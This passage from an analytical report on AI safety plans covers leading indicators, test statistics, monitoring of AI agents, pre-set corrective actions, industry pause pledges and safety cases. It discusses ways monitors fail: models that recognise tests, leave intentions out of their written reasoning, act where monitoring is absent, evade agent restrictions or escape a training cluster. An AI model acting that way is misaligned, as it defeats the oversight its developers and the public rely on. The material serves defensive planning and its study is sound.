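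Leveson defines a leading indicator as a warning sign, early enough to prevent an accident, that an assumption has failed or become dangerously weak. Each indicator needs a record of the assumption, how and when someone will check it, and what they will do if it is false. After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, for example, NASA created an independent authority to approve engineering decisions. This protected the astronauts only as long as engineers sought its approval, and they might work around it if reviews took too long. Leveson therefore suggests tracking how long approvals take. An AI company whose safety team must approve every release could do the same.

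Collecting more data is no substitute for this reasoning. NASA was gathering 600 measurements a month before Columbia was lost, and none of them helped to predict the loss. By contrast, a few simple checks would have exposed the weaknesses behind the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen in Germany. The safety of the airspace depended on two controllers being on duty, on pilots obeying their onboard collision warning if it conflicted with an instruction from the ground, and on airlines training them to do so. The Swiss control centre had been running with fewer controllers at night for some time, and the airline had long neglected the training, but apparently nobody had been checking for either problem.

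People can also disable an indicator while appearing to keep it. Before the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, the plant's operators switched off the refrigeration that kept a toxic chemical cool. They then raised the threshold of the high-temperature alarm to match, which removed any early warning that the chemical was heating up. An AI company could do the same by raising a capability threshold shortly before a model reached it. A plan should therefore require the company to record and justify any change to a threshold, just as it would a violation.

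There is limited but concrete evidence that Leveson's approach finds useful indicators. Dokas and colleagues applied a related method to a water treatment plant and identified 43 warning signs, 37 of which were new to the plant. The plant's managers adopted 14. These counts don't show whether the new signs prevented accidents.

Leveson's method suits loss of control better than Campos and colleagues' method because it doesn't need a historical rate. But a regulator can't use it to judge whether the total risk is acceptable, since a list of assumptions that could fail doesn't give a probability. For misuse, where experts can at least measure some of the steps, a rough estimate of the risk, with the reasoning behind it, also seems worth having.

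### Tying a measurement to a claim

An indicator is useful only if someone knows what follows when it crosses its threshold. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, has a strict rule for this. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines a safety performance indicator as a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim in a safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, that claim is false and the company has to repair its argument.

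Koopman (2021) uses the example of a claim that a car avoids pedestrians. This claim rests on smaller ones, such as that the car detects pedestrians, steers around them, and stops if it can't. An engineer might report that one camera misses 1% of the objects in front of it. That figure alone isn't a safety performance indicator, because the danger depends on whether the other sensors catch what the camera misses. The threshold for an acceptable miss rate has to come from the argument about how the sensors work together.

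An AI safety plan should state which results would show that an assumption is false. A report that a monitor flagged 200 conversations in a week could be good or bad news. A company could instead claim that fewer than one in 10,000 attempts to get past its biology safeguards succeed, and treat a higher success rate in its own attacks as proof that the claim is false. Anyone who saw the results would then know what they meant for the safety case.

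Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, point out that a claim can be false while its indicator stays within its limit. The indicator may not catch every way the claim can fail, and a large safety case contains more claims than anyone can measure. They also distinguish lagging indicators, which count harm that has already happened, from leading indicators, which warn of harm to come. UL 4600 does not allow a company to rely on lagging indicators alone. The case for leading indicators is even stronger for frontier AI, because the first serious incident might be irreversible.

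### What a run without failures shows

Developers often support a claim of safety by reporting that a model passed every test. How much this proves depends on the number of tests. If a model fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

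The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided the sample has more than 30 patients.

With 300 clean runs, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. A 1% failure rate would produce 10,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 runs cannot establish that. The developer would need about three million clean runs to support a claim of no more than one failure per million uses in this way.

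Even this bound is too low if the runs are not independent. Suppose the 300 runs consist of ten scenarios, each reworded 30 times, and the model handles all rewordings of a scenario alike. The developer then has ten trials rather than 300, and the exact upper bound is 26%. The runs must also resemble real use, and randomly chosen inputs do not resemble those of an attacker searching for the one that works.

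The bound is also easy to misuse in later calculations. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper 95% bounds, though chosen for caution, can backfire when used in predictions or decisions. For example, a company might be choosing between an old filter with 30,000 clean runs and a new one with 300. The bounds are 0.01% and 1%, so the old filter looks a hundred times safer, but the difference reflects only how often the company has tested each one. If engineers have good reasons to think the new filter is better, the company should include those reasons in its estimate and state the remaining uncertainty.

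### How often to test

Testing a model once shows how far it was from danger on that day. One of Barnett and Thiergart's seven assumptions about future models is that there is a sufficient gap between an early warning and the dangerous ability. Whether a gap is sufficient depends on how fast capabilities grow and how long the developer needs to respond.

Suppose a company believes that a model becomes dangerous once it can complete hacking tasks that take an expert 40 hours. It sets its threshold at 10 hours, which leaves a fourfold gap. If the length of task that its models can complete doubles every four months, the gap closes after two doublings:

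time to close the gap = doubling time × log₂(gap) = 4 × log₂(4) = 8 months

As with the readings of the dam's drain, the detection delay can be as long as the interval between tests, so the plan works only if:

test interval + response time < 8 months

A company that tests every six months and needs three months to put new safeguards in place could take up to nine months to respond, and by then its models could manage tasks of about 48 hours. If it tested every four months, it would have the safeguards in place within seven months, when its models could manage tasks of about 34 hours.

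A one-month margin is easily lost. If capabilities doubled every three months, the gap would close in six months. If a model could manage 15 hours but weak elicitation showed only 10, the real gap would be less than threefold and would close in under six months. The company could test more often, set a lower threshold, or prepare its safeguards before it needs them. Campos and colleagues favour early preparation because strong safeguards take a long time to build and a developer close to a release date is under commercial pressure to weaken them.

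The calculation also treats progress as smooth, but models arrive one at a time. A single new model could cross the whole gap between two scheduled tests. A plan should therefore require a test after a set increase in computing power as well as after a set number of months.

### Misses and false alarms

A detector can miss a real violation or raise a false alarm when no violation has occurred. Moving the detector's threshold usually makes one of these errors rarer and the other more common, so readers learn very little from a plan that gives only one error rate. For example, a monitor that never raised an alarm would have no false alarms but would miss every violation.

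Koopman and Kane describe a safety case that allows one incident of some type per 100 million kilometres. A single incident does not refute the safety case, because it may be the one allowed, so someone has to decide how many incidents would. The table compares a fleet at exactly the permitted rate with one at three times that rate, assuming that incidents occur independently.

| Distance driven | Alarm at | False alarms at the permitted rate | Misses at three times the permitted rate |
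|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million km | 2 incidents | 26% | 20% |
| 100 million km | 3 incidents | 8% | 42% |
| 100 million km | 4 incidents | 2% | 65% |
| 500 million km | 10 incidents | 3% | 7% |

With 100 million kilometres of data, no threshold keeps both error rates acceptably low. Five times as much data lowers both rates, but if the fleet needs a month to drive 100 million kilometres, the company has to wait five months for the result. More reliable detection often takes longer, and the plan has to allow time for it.

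When violations are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can overwhelm reviewers. Suppose an AI company runs a million agent sessions a week, and in ten of them the agent tries to evade its restrictions. A monitor that misses 10% of these attempts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions would catch nine attempts and raise about 10,000 false alarms. If each took ten minutes to check, the company would need more than 40 full-time reviewers. Raising the monitor's threshold until it flagged only one harmless session in 10,000 would cut the false alarms to about 100, but the monitor might then miss six of the ten attempts.

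Companies can reduce this burden with several layers of monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a system in which probes look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity, other models examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents can read the full transcript and decide whether a person should intervene. If each of three layers wrongly passed on 5% of harmless sessions, only one harmless session in 8,000 would reach a person. But if each layer caught only 90% of real violations, the three together would catch about 73%. Both figures assume that the layers err independently, so a company needs to measure the whole chain as well as each layer.

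To measure how often its monitoring misses violations, a company needs known violations, which it usually has to stage. If a monitor catches all of 60 staged attacks, the miss rate could still be up to 5% under the 3/n rule, and real attacks may be harder to spot than staged ones. OpenAI replayed the activity from its July 2026 security incident, and its new monitoring raised an alarm. Even if OpenAI had not built the monitoring with that incident in mind, one detected case would be consistent with a miss rate as high as 95%.

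### What the detector itself assumes

The most basic assumption behind all of these calculations is that the model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real deployment. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it undermines the 3/n rule in particular. If a model recognised 270 of 300 test runs and behaved well in those for that reason, only the other 30 runs would be evidence of its ordinary behaviour, and the developer would not know which runs those were. The upper bound would rise from 1% to about 10%.

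Developers can make tests more realistic and compare a model's behaviour in tests with samples of its real work. They can also check the model's writing for signs that it has recognised a test, though it may recognise one without mentioning it.

Many monitors also rely on the assumption that a model's written reasoning reflects what it is doing. OpenAI uses the term monitorability for how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves it out. Evidence from 2025 was mixed. OpenAI found that monitors with access to a model's reasoning caught considerably more problems than monitors with access only to its actions and final answers. But when Anthropic gave models hints that changed their answers, the models usually did not mention the hints in their reasoning.

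Reading a model's reasoning is a good way to find violations, but finding none is weak evidence that there are none. Monitorability can change as developers train a model further, and OpenAI says it evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. A plan that relies on reading reasoning should set a threshold for monitorability, because if monitorability falls, the miss rate that the company measured on an earlier model no longer applies.

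A monitor can also miss violations because it does not cover the activity where they occur. OpenAI says that it monitors its frontier models in most of their deployments, inside and outside the company, and in every internal deployment where they can use tools. Outsiders cannot measure how much is left unmonitored. If violations were spread evenly, a monitor that covered 95% of activity and caught 90% of the violations in it would catch about 86% overall. But a model or an attacker that knew where the monitor was absent could act only there, and the monitor would catch nothing. Carlucci and colleagues analysed a generic AI company, reconstructed from public documents, and found similar reasons to doubt coverage, including that monitoring left out some categories of code.

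They also questioned whether monitoring with a 30-minute delay is fast enough for the speed at which AI agents act. An agent that issued a command every two seconds would issue 900 in that time. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, OpenAI designed its system to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. Taken literally, that target is measured from detection, so it doesn't limit how long a violation can go undetected. A plan should measure the delay from the violation itself, as OpenAI and others were able to do when they reconstructed the incidents of 2026.

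Ratiu and colleagues suggest adding indicators that check whether the other indicators work. One detects accidents that happened although no indicator lower in the safety case crossed its threshold, which means the early warnings did not work. Another detects when a high-level claim fails while every indicator beneath it remains normal. Both reveal a gap only after something has gone wrong, so an AI developer would have to apply them to near misses and staged attacks as well as to real harm.

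These further indicators also rest on assumptions, and adding more layers never removes that problem. Using detectors that would fail for different reasons helps more. If two monitors each miss 10% of violations independently, together they miss 1%. But if both depend on the model's written reasoning, a model that leaves out its intentions may get past both. A record of network traffic doesn't depend on what the model writes, provided the model cannot alter the record.

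## Deciding corrective action in advance

When a monitor raises an alarm, the people who receive it may have only hours to respond and strong reasons to wait. The model may be a week from release, a competitor may be about to release first, and colleagues may think the alarm is false. A company that decides its response in advance does not have to debate it under these pressures.

### What a corrective action must specify

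A planned corrective action has seven parts. The plan states what observation triggers the action and what people will then do. It names the person responsible, gives that person authority to act even when doing so costs the company money, and sets a deadline. It also needs a fallback in case the action fails and a condition for resuming normal work.

In the hypothetical plan against the theft of model weights, a duty engineer disconnects the computing cluster. The plan has five of the seven parts. It does not state whether the engineer may interrupt a $100 million training run without first calling the chief executive, or what to do if the thief has disabled the disconnect switch.

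Published plans are often vague about who has the authority to act. In their analysis of a generic developer, Carlucci and colleagues found nobody responsible for carrying out four of the controls. One of the four was pausing or restricting a model, or handing its work to a weaker but trusted one. They found an executive who could approve a temporary internal deployment before a full audit, but nobody with the power to cut a deployment back. They accept that companies may have such people without saying so publicly, but an outsider still cannot tell whether anyone can order a pause.

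The deadline has to cover the time spent deciding as well as the time spent acting. Carlucci and colleagues describe a stop command that comes after an AI system has done harm, because the warning reached the person in charge too late or the company took too long to decide. Suppose three managers must approve a shutdown in turn, and each has four hours to answer. An agent that issues a command every two seconds could issue 21,600 commands in the 12 hours the approvals may take.

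How drastic the action should be depends on how likely the alarm is to be real. In the simplest case, a company should act when:

p × L > C

Acting on an alarm is worthwhile when the probability that it is genuine, multiplied by the harm the action would prevent, exceeds the cost of acting. If the harm is $1 billion, pausing some agents for a day at a cost of $1 million is worthwhile once the probability exceeds 0.1%. Withdrawing a product at a cost of $200 million requires a probability above 20%. A plan can therefore set a low threshold for cheap, reversible actions and a higher one for expensive actions. But the company bears the whole cost of acting, while most of the harm may fall on other people. This is a reason to set thresholds before the costs are immediate, and to give authority to act to someone whose pay doesn't depend on the release.

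### METR's components and if-then commitments

The format goes back to 2023, when METR listed the key components of a responsible scaling policy, or RSP, the type of document from which today's safety frameworks developed. There were five:

- **Limits:** the observations that would show it is unsafe to keep making models more capable under the existing protections.
- **Protections:** the measures that contain the danger up to those limits, such as security against theft.
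- **Evaluation:** the procedure for catching early signs that a model is approaching a limit.
- **Response:** what the company will do if a model passes a limit before the protections improve, including whether it is prepared to pause.
- **Accountability:** how outsiders can verify that the company keeps its commitments, criticise them, and see that it does not change them hastily or in secret.

Limits and evaluation determine when to take corrective action, the response is the action itself, and better protections are the condition for resuming. A named person, a deadline and a fallback are not separate components, so a company could cover all five and still leave its staff unsure who should act first.

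Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, condensed the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. Under an if-then commitment, if a model has a certain dangerous capability, certain safeguards must be in place, and the developer will delay development or deployment if it needs time to provide them. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a biological weapon, its developer must first ensure that ordinary users cannot obtain that guidance.

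People who disagree about when dangerous capabilities will arrive can still agree on such a rule. Someone who expects them in thirty years gives up little by signing, because they don't expect the condition to apply soon. But if a model acquires the capability when no adequate safeguard exists, the developer must stop until it or someone else invents one. That promise is much easier to make while the capability is remote than when a model is close to it.

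### Pairing a limit with a response

Safety engineers have a method for pairing every limit with a response. In the version Carlucci and colleagues used, analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, or dangerous states, that could lead to them. For each hazard, they write one constraint requiring the system to stay out of that state and a second, in if-then form, that applies if the system enters it anyway.

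One hazard is that a company's safeguards fall short of what its model can do. The first constraint requires the safeguards to match or exceed the model's capabilities and autonomy at all times. If they no longer do, the second constraint requires the company to detect the mismatch and then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to work that the current safeguards can cover.

One rule might prohibit a developer from releasing a model without safeguards. A matching rule would cover what the developer does if it learns, a month after release, that the model is more capable than the tests showed. A reader can check a whole framework by looking for a matching rule for each prohibition.

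The second constraint still lacks a person, a deadline and a test for the mismatch. Carlucci and colleagues' analysis suggests one useful trigger. When a company replaces one internal model with a better one, the agents change immediately, but the monitors are still set up for the old model. The upgrade itself can therefore be the trigger. Without waiting for a warning sign, the company would restrict the new model until someone has tested the monitors against it.

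### One complete entry

The entry below is for an invented company whose AI agents write much of its code. The company fears that an agent might hide something in the software that trains the next model.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Our monitoring misses fewer than 10% of our coding agents' attempts to get around their restrictions. |
| Standing precaution | Code that agents write waits 21 days before it can affect training. |
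| Indicator | Every Monday the red team hides 200 new staged attempts in ordinary work and counts how many the monitoring misses. |
| Threshold | 17 or more misses. |
| Action | The agents lose permission to change code or start jobs. All waiting code stays out of training until staff have reviewed it. |
| Person responsible | The safety engineer on duty, or a named deputy if the engineer does not answer within ten minutes. |
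| Authority | The engineer needs nobody's approval. Only the board's safety committee can overrule the action, in writing, and the company publishes its reasons within 30 days. |
| Deadline | One hour after the test result. |
| Fallback | If any agent can still act after an hour, the head of infrastructure disconnects the machines. |
| Condition for resuming | Engineers have found and fixed the cause, the monitoring then misses 12 or fewer staged attempts in each of two consecutive weekly tests, and an outside evaluator has seen the results. |

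The threshold is 17 misses out of 200, below the 20 that would equal 10%, because chance affects the count. If the monitoring normally misses 5% of attempts, it will miss about ten in a typical week and 17 or more in about 2.4% of weeks, so the company should expect roughly one false alarm a year. If the true miss rate rises to 10%, a single test has about a 79% chance of raising the alarm, and the chance that at least one of two tests raises it is about 96%.

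These figures are the reason for the 21-day wait, which gives the company time to respond before the agent's code is used, however fast the agent works. If the monitoring gets worse just after a Monday test, the company has a 96% chance of finding out within 14 days. The response takes an hour, or somewhat longer if the fallback is needed, so code from the first day of weakened monitoring would still be waiting. With a ten-day wait, only one test would come in time, and it would miss about a fifth of failures.

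Restarting the agents is harder than stopping them. Monitoring that still missed 10% of attempts would have about a 0.1% chance of passing both tests. Monitoring restored to its usual 5% miss rate would pass both at the first try about 63% of the time, and would need nearly three weeks on average to pass two in a row. Between false alarms and the wait to restart, the company would lose roughly three weeks of agent work a year even if nothing ever went wrong. A board that finds this loss too large should say so when it approves the plan, because it will be no more willing to accept the loss in the week of an alarm.

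A reviewer could point out weaknesses in this entry. It relies on staged attempts, which have their usual limits. The waiting period also would not stop an agent from copying the model's weights to an outside computer, so theft needs a separate entry.

### The federal practices of October 2026

Three American agencies have published guidance on much the same problem: NIST, which sets technical standards; the NSA, an intelligence agency; and CISA, which works on defence against cyberattacks. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents with little supervision. According to ExecutiveGov, the agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" to comply with an executive order.

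A control incident is an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. A near-miss is an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If an attacker plants instructions in the material an agent reads, the agencies count the resulting actions as instructed, so they do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident.

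Developers should prepare both technical controls and their organisation. They should give agents only the access their task requires, and expect agents to find and exploit security mistakes. They should also write a control policy that sets the response to defined scenarios, and build systems to enforce it automatically. This policy comes close to a list of corrective actions. To prepare the organisation, developers should agree on indicators and severity scores, run drills and bring in outside auditors.

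The third practice is to monitor for unexpected activity, and the fourth is to test and protect the monitors. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes monitoring the model, the software around it, the computer it runs on and the network. Developers should also plant canaries, which are decoys that reveal when an agent has gone somewhere it should not.

**Respond.** The fifth practice is to preserve evidence, including the model's weights and any actions that the controls rejected. The sixth is to stop the activity by automatically shutting down the affected agents, pausing similar ones and revoking any passwords or keys the agents obtained. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that developers should have a shutdown policy for when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it. The invented entry above has no such policy, so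 if monitoring failed on a Tuesday, the agents could work unmonitored until the following Monday.

The seventh practice, recovery, is to verify containment before restarting. Developers rebuild from clean copies, confirm that the controls work, and check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. They also record how much risk they are accepting. After an incident during training, they should avoid a recovery that makes later misbehaviour harder to detect. If a developer simply penalised a model whenever a monitor caught it, the model might learn to keep misbehaving without being caught.

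**Report.** The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and inform the public. Developers decide for themselves whether to report incidents and near-misses to the agencies when the law doesn't require it.

In the table, the account of practices three to ten follows National Law Review and The Vanguard USA.

| Part of a corrective action | What the agencies recommend | What stays open |
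|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Indicators, criteria and severity scores, agreed in advance | The values, and the scale of severity, which the agencies list as future work |
| Action | Shut down affected agents, pause similar ones, revoke access | How similar an agent must be |
| Person responsible | Senior leaders must be satisfied with the risk before a start or restart | Who orders a shutdown that is not automatic |
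| Authority against commercial interest | Outside auditors and evaluators assess the controls | Who can overrule leaders who want to continue |
| Deadline | Rapid containment, and publication as early as feasible | Any number of minutes, hours or days |
| Fallback | Shutdown if controls or monitors fail | What to do if the shutdown fails |
| Condition for resuming | Clean rebuild, working controls, proof that they would have caught the incident | How much remaining risk is too much |

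The guidance is most specific about restarting work and least specific about who has the authority to stop it. General guidance can reasonably let each developer set the numbers, since a safe delay depends on what the agents can reach. Leaving open who can stop the work is harder to justify. The senior leaders who approve the restart are also under the most pressure to release a product.

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by the co-founder of a security company, objects that the guidance is not written for outside organisations, although agents under test have reached some that were not training or evaluating anything. It also says the guidance leaves out the accounts and access keys through which an agent acts on other people's systems, even though those systems keep records the agent did not write. A plan could address both points by stating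 who contacts an affected organisation, and how soon.

Although these practices are voluntary, National Law Review expects them to become the benchmark for judging whether a developer behaved reasonably. If courts and insurers use them that way, a developer without a written shutdown policy would have to explain why it has none.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

A fully specified corrective action is of little use if the company will abandon it when it becomes expensive. The best-known test of this is Anthropic's pledge to pause. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced a general commitment with a much narrower one.

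| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Anthropic cannot put the required safeguards in place before a model reaches the next capability level | Anthropic has a model able to automate AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one |
| Action | Pause development and deployment | Delay development and deployment as needed |
| Condition for resuming | The required safeguards are in place | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |

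According to GovAI, Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. But it turned some future requirements into recommendations for the whole industry, including the fourth level of RAND's scale of security against theft. In exchange, Anthropic promised to make its decisions more transparent and accountable, chiefly through the roadmap and the risk reports.

Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because a company that stops alone falls behind, which would itself be bad for safety. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also cited the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic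 no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

This argument can be right, as some invented figures show. Suppose three rivals would each add a 2% yearly chance of catastrophe if Anthropic stopped, but only 1.5% if it stayed at the frontier and raised their standards, and that Anthropic's own models add 1%. The total is about 5.5% if Anthropic continues and 6% if it stops, so continuing is safer. If its models instead passed a dangerous threshold without the safeguards and added 3%, continuing would bring the total to 7.5%, and stopping would be safer. The old pledge applied only in this second situation.

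Anthropic could answer that its rivals' models would be more dangerous by then too. If their figures also tripled, stopping would give 18% and continuing 16.5%. So the argument depends on how much Anthropic's example changes what its rivals do, and there is little evidence about that. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. He says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some recruits cite whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about.

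Critics also objected to breaking a promise at all, whatever the merits of the change. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and some concluded no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that the policy had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers made no similar ones. He conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself to keep them regardless.

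Some people had apparently got that impression from Anthropic's own staff. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls that in almost every conversation about the policy, employees described it as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI companies, claimed he had been right to call the policy empty. In the LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a reader sensibly asked where he had said so beforehand.

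The warning in the old text weakens the charge of deceit, but it also means the pledge was never as strong as it sounded. Outsiders could have spotted this by reading the terms for changing the policy as closely as the terms for pausing. The terms for changing it still matter, since Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. A company that can rewrite its commitments at any time can always comply with the current version. It could make them firmer by requiring several months' notice before it weakens one, and by keeping the old terms in force for any violation that has already begun.

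### Proposals for limits on every developer

On 30 November 2026 the heads of both Anthropic and OpenAI published proposals for limits that would apply to their competitors as well. Amodei still considers a pause in AI development neither feasible nor desirable, but wants to slow it down. He outlined five principles for legislation, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out in detail:

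- Developers would assess the risk before training a new frontier model and before using it internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
- A government agency or licensed third party would test and audit models, and the authorities could block one that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Independent evaluators would have access similar to an employee's.
- Developers would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, and a regulator could extend the wait.
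- The authorities could block the training or deployment of a model past a certain capability level if its safeguards did not meet the standard for that level.

The last principle closely resembles the pledge that Anthropic had dropped nine months earlier. Both call for a developer to stop when it reaches a capability level without matching safeguards. But the principle would have a regulator give the order, and every frontier developer would be subject to it. This is consistent with Anthropic's reason for dropping the pledge, since a company that stops under such a law does not fall behind rivals who are bound by it too. The law would not cover developers in other countries.

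Amodei's waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors without human involvement. Its effect depends on how fast that cycle runs. If developers need b days to build the next model with the help of the latest one, and must first wait w days, they can complete 365/(b + w) generations a year:

| Days to build the next model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
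|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 36.5 | 15.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

A 60-day wait would slow progress by a third when development cycles are slow and by about six-sevenths when they are very fast. The slowdown is therefore smallest while people still do most of the work, and largest when they would otherwise have the least time to understand each new model. The table overstates the slowdown if developers can keep working on the successor with an older model while they wait.

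Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself that exempts security and safety work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company decides which work counts as safety. The blog makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's delay in training its next model (also reported in Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*): outsiders never saw the original schedule, and Anthropic alone decides when the condition for resuming is met.

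Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, argue in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), their reason is that even a perfectly aligned system could end up outside human control. The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on monitorability, because models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable.

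They propose to base the thresholds on perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of words, or parts of words, in a test text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the one that came next. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. A better predictor would score lower. Perplexity takes little compute to measure and is a single number, so it is a convenient trigger. But companies would have to use the same text, divide it into the same units and keep it out of their training data. Further training can also teach a model to hack or to carry out long tasks without making it much better at predicting text, so a model could become more dangerous without crossing the threshold.

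The two proposals differ most over authority. Amodei would give regulators the power to stop a developer, whereas Altman and Brockman urge developers to work out common standards together. OpenAI says it now makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and has decided to publish its perplexity over time. Publishing this would help others see when a threshold was near, but would not oblige anyone to stop there.

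Neither proposal satisfied those who want firmer limits. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that US Representative Greg Casar called for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. thezvi supports most of Amodei's first three principles but doubts that they would constrain companies much, because a company could write a risk report that met the rules and revealed little. Daily Sabah had already reported in June that the AI researcher Gary Marcus regarded both companies' talk of a slowdown as marketing ahead of their share offerings.

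More detail could settle some of these doubts. Amodei writes that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He does not say what observation would change his belief, and thezvi sees no explanation of how Amodei would find out that he was wrong. Altman acknowledged that his proposal was a high-level idea and that the details would matter a lot. He and Brockman have named a measure for the first threshold, but not the value at which a developer would have to stop.

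## Safety cases and the record of other industries

A company could write down its assumptions, choose good indicators and assign every corrective action without being able to explain why these steps make its model safe. A safety case must give that explanation by setting out the reasoning from the evidence to a claim about one system, so that a reader can look for flaws in it. Engineers have used safety cases for decades with mixed results, and AI companies have begun to use them too.

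### How a safety case fits together

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this bridge can carry 40-tonne lorries". The developer breaks the claim into smaller ones, argues that these are enough to establish it, and supports the smallest claims with evidence such as test results or inspection records. Reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the argument convinces them, so the burden of proof is on the developer.

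A defeater is a reason why the argument might fail. The philosopher John Pollock used the term in his work on reasoning that new information can overturn. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, later adapted it for engineers and distinguished three kinds. Suppose the only evidence for the bridge is that one lorry crossed it safely. A crack that appears the next day is a rebutting defeater, because it suggests that the claim is false. A faulty weighbridge is an undermining defeater, because the lorry may have weighed only 30 tonnes. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the claim follows from the evidence, even if the evidence is sound. For example, one lorry crossing alone doesn't show that the bridge can hold six in a traffic jam.

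The table sketches a safety case for an invented AI company. The three components of an assessable plan are in bold.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | While we train this model, it will not cause serious harm outside our computing cluster. |
| Scope | One training run of 30 days on one cluster. |
| Argument | The model can cause harm outside only by connecting to an outside computer. It is unlikely to manage this, and if it does, we will stop it before it can do serious damage. |
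| Evidence | Inspectors found every known route out of the cluster closed. Our strongest model tried 300 times to find another and failed. In 20 drills, the stop command always took effect within a minute. |
| **Assumption** | The model would need more than two minutes of outside contact to do serious damage. |
| **Indicator** | A device that the model cannot reach checks every minute for connections to unapproved addresses. The threshold is one connection. |
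| **Corrective action** | A controller stops the model within a minute, without waiting for a person. The engineer on duty keeps it off until the team has closed the route and our strongest model has failed in 300 new attempts. |
| Rebutting defeater | In an earlier run under the same controls, a model damaged an outside computer. |
| Undermining defeater | The model that made the 300 attempts was weaker than the one now in training. |
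| Undercutting defeater | The model could cause harm without any connection, by hiding a fault in code that staff later use elsewhere. |

The argument needs both of its parts, because 300 failed attempts are compatible with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt. At that rate, a model that made 1,000 attempts during training would have about a 63% chance of getting out at least once. The claim therefore depends heavily on the indicator and the corrective action, and both depend on the two-minute assumption. A critic would attack that assumption first, since an agent could issue dozens of commands in two minutes.

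An indicator is in effect a defeater that someone monitors for. The company needs to answer the other defeaters before training starts. It could repeat the 300 attempts with a newer model, and either add an argument about hidden faults or narrow its claim to exclude them. Goodenough and colleagues suggested measuring confidence by the share of known defeaters that engineers have eliminated, such as nine out of ten. This count helps track the work, but a team can easily inflate it by listing and answering nine trivial doubts while leaving the serious one unanswered.

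### The proposal of October 2024

*Safety cases for frontier AI*, by Marie Buhl and colleagues at GovAI, was an early proposal to use this method on frontier models. A developer would write the case before a major decision, an independent party would review it, and the company's board or a regulator would then decide. As well as showing that it had followed its own safety framework, the developer would have to justify the framework, for instance by explaining why a model below the capability thresholds is safe enough to release.

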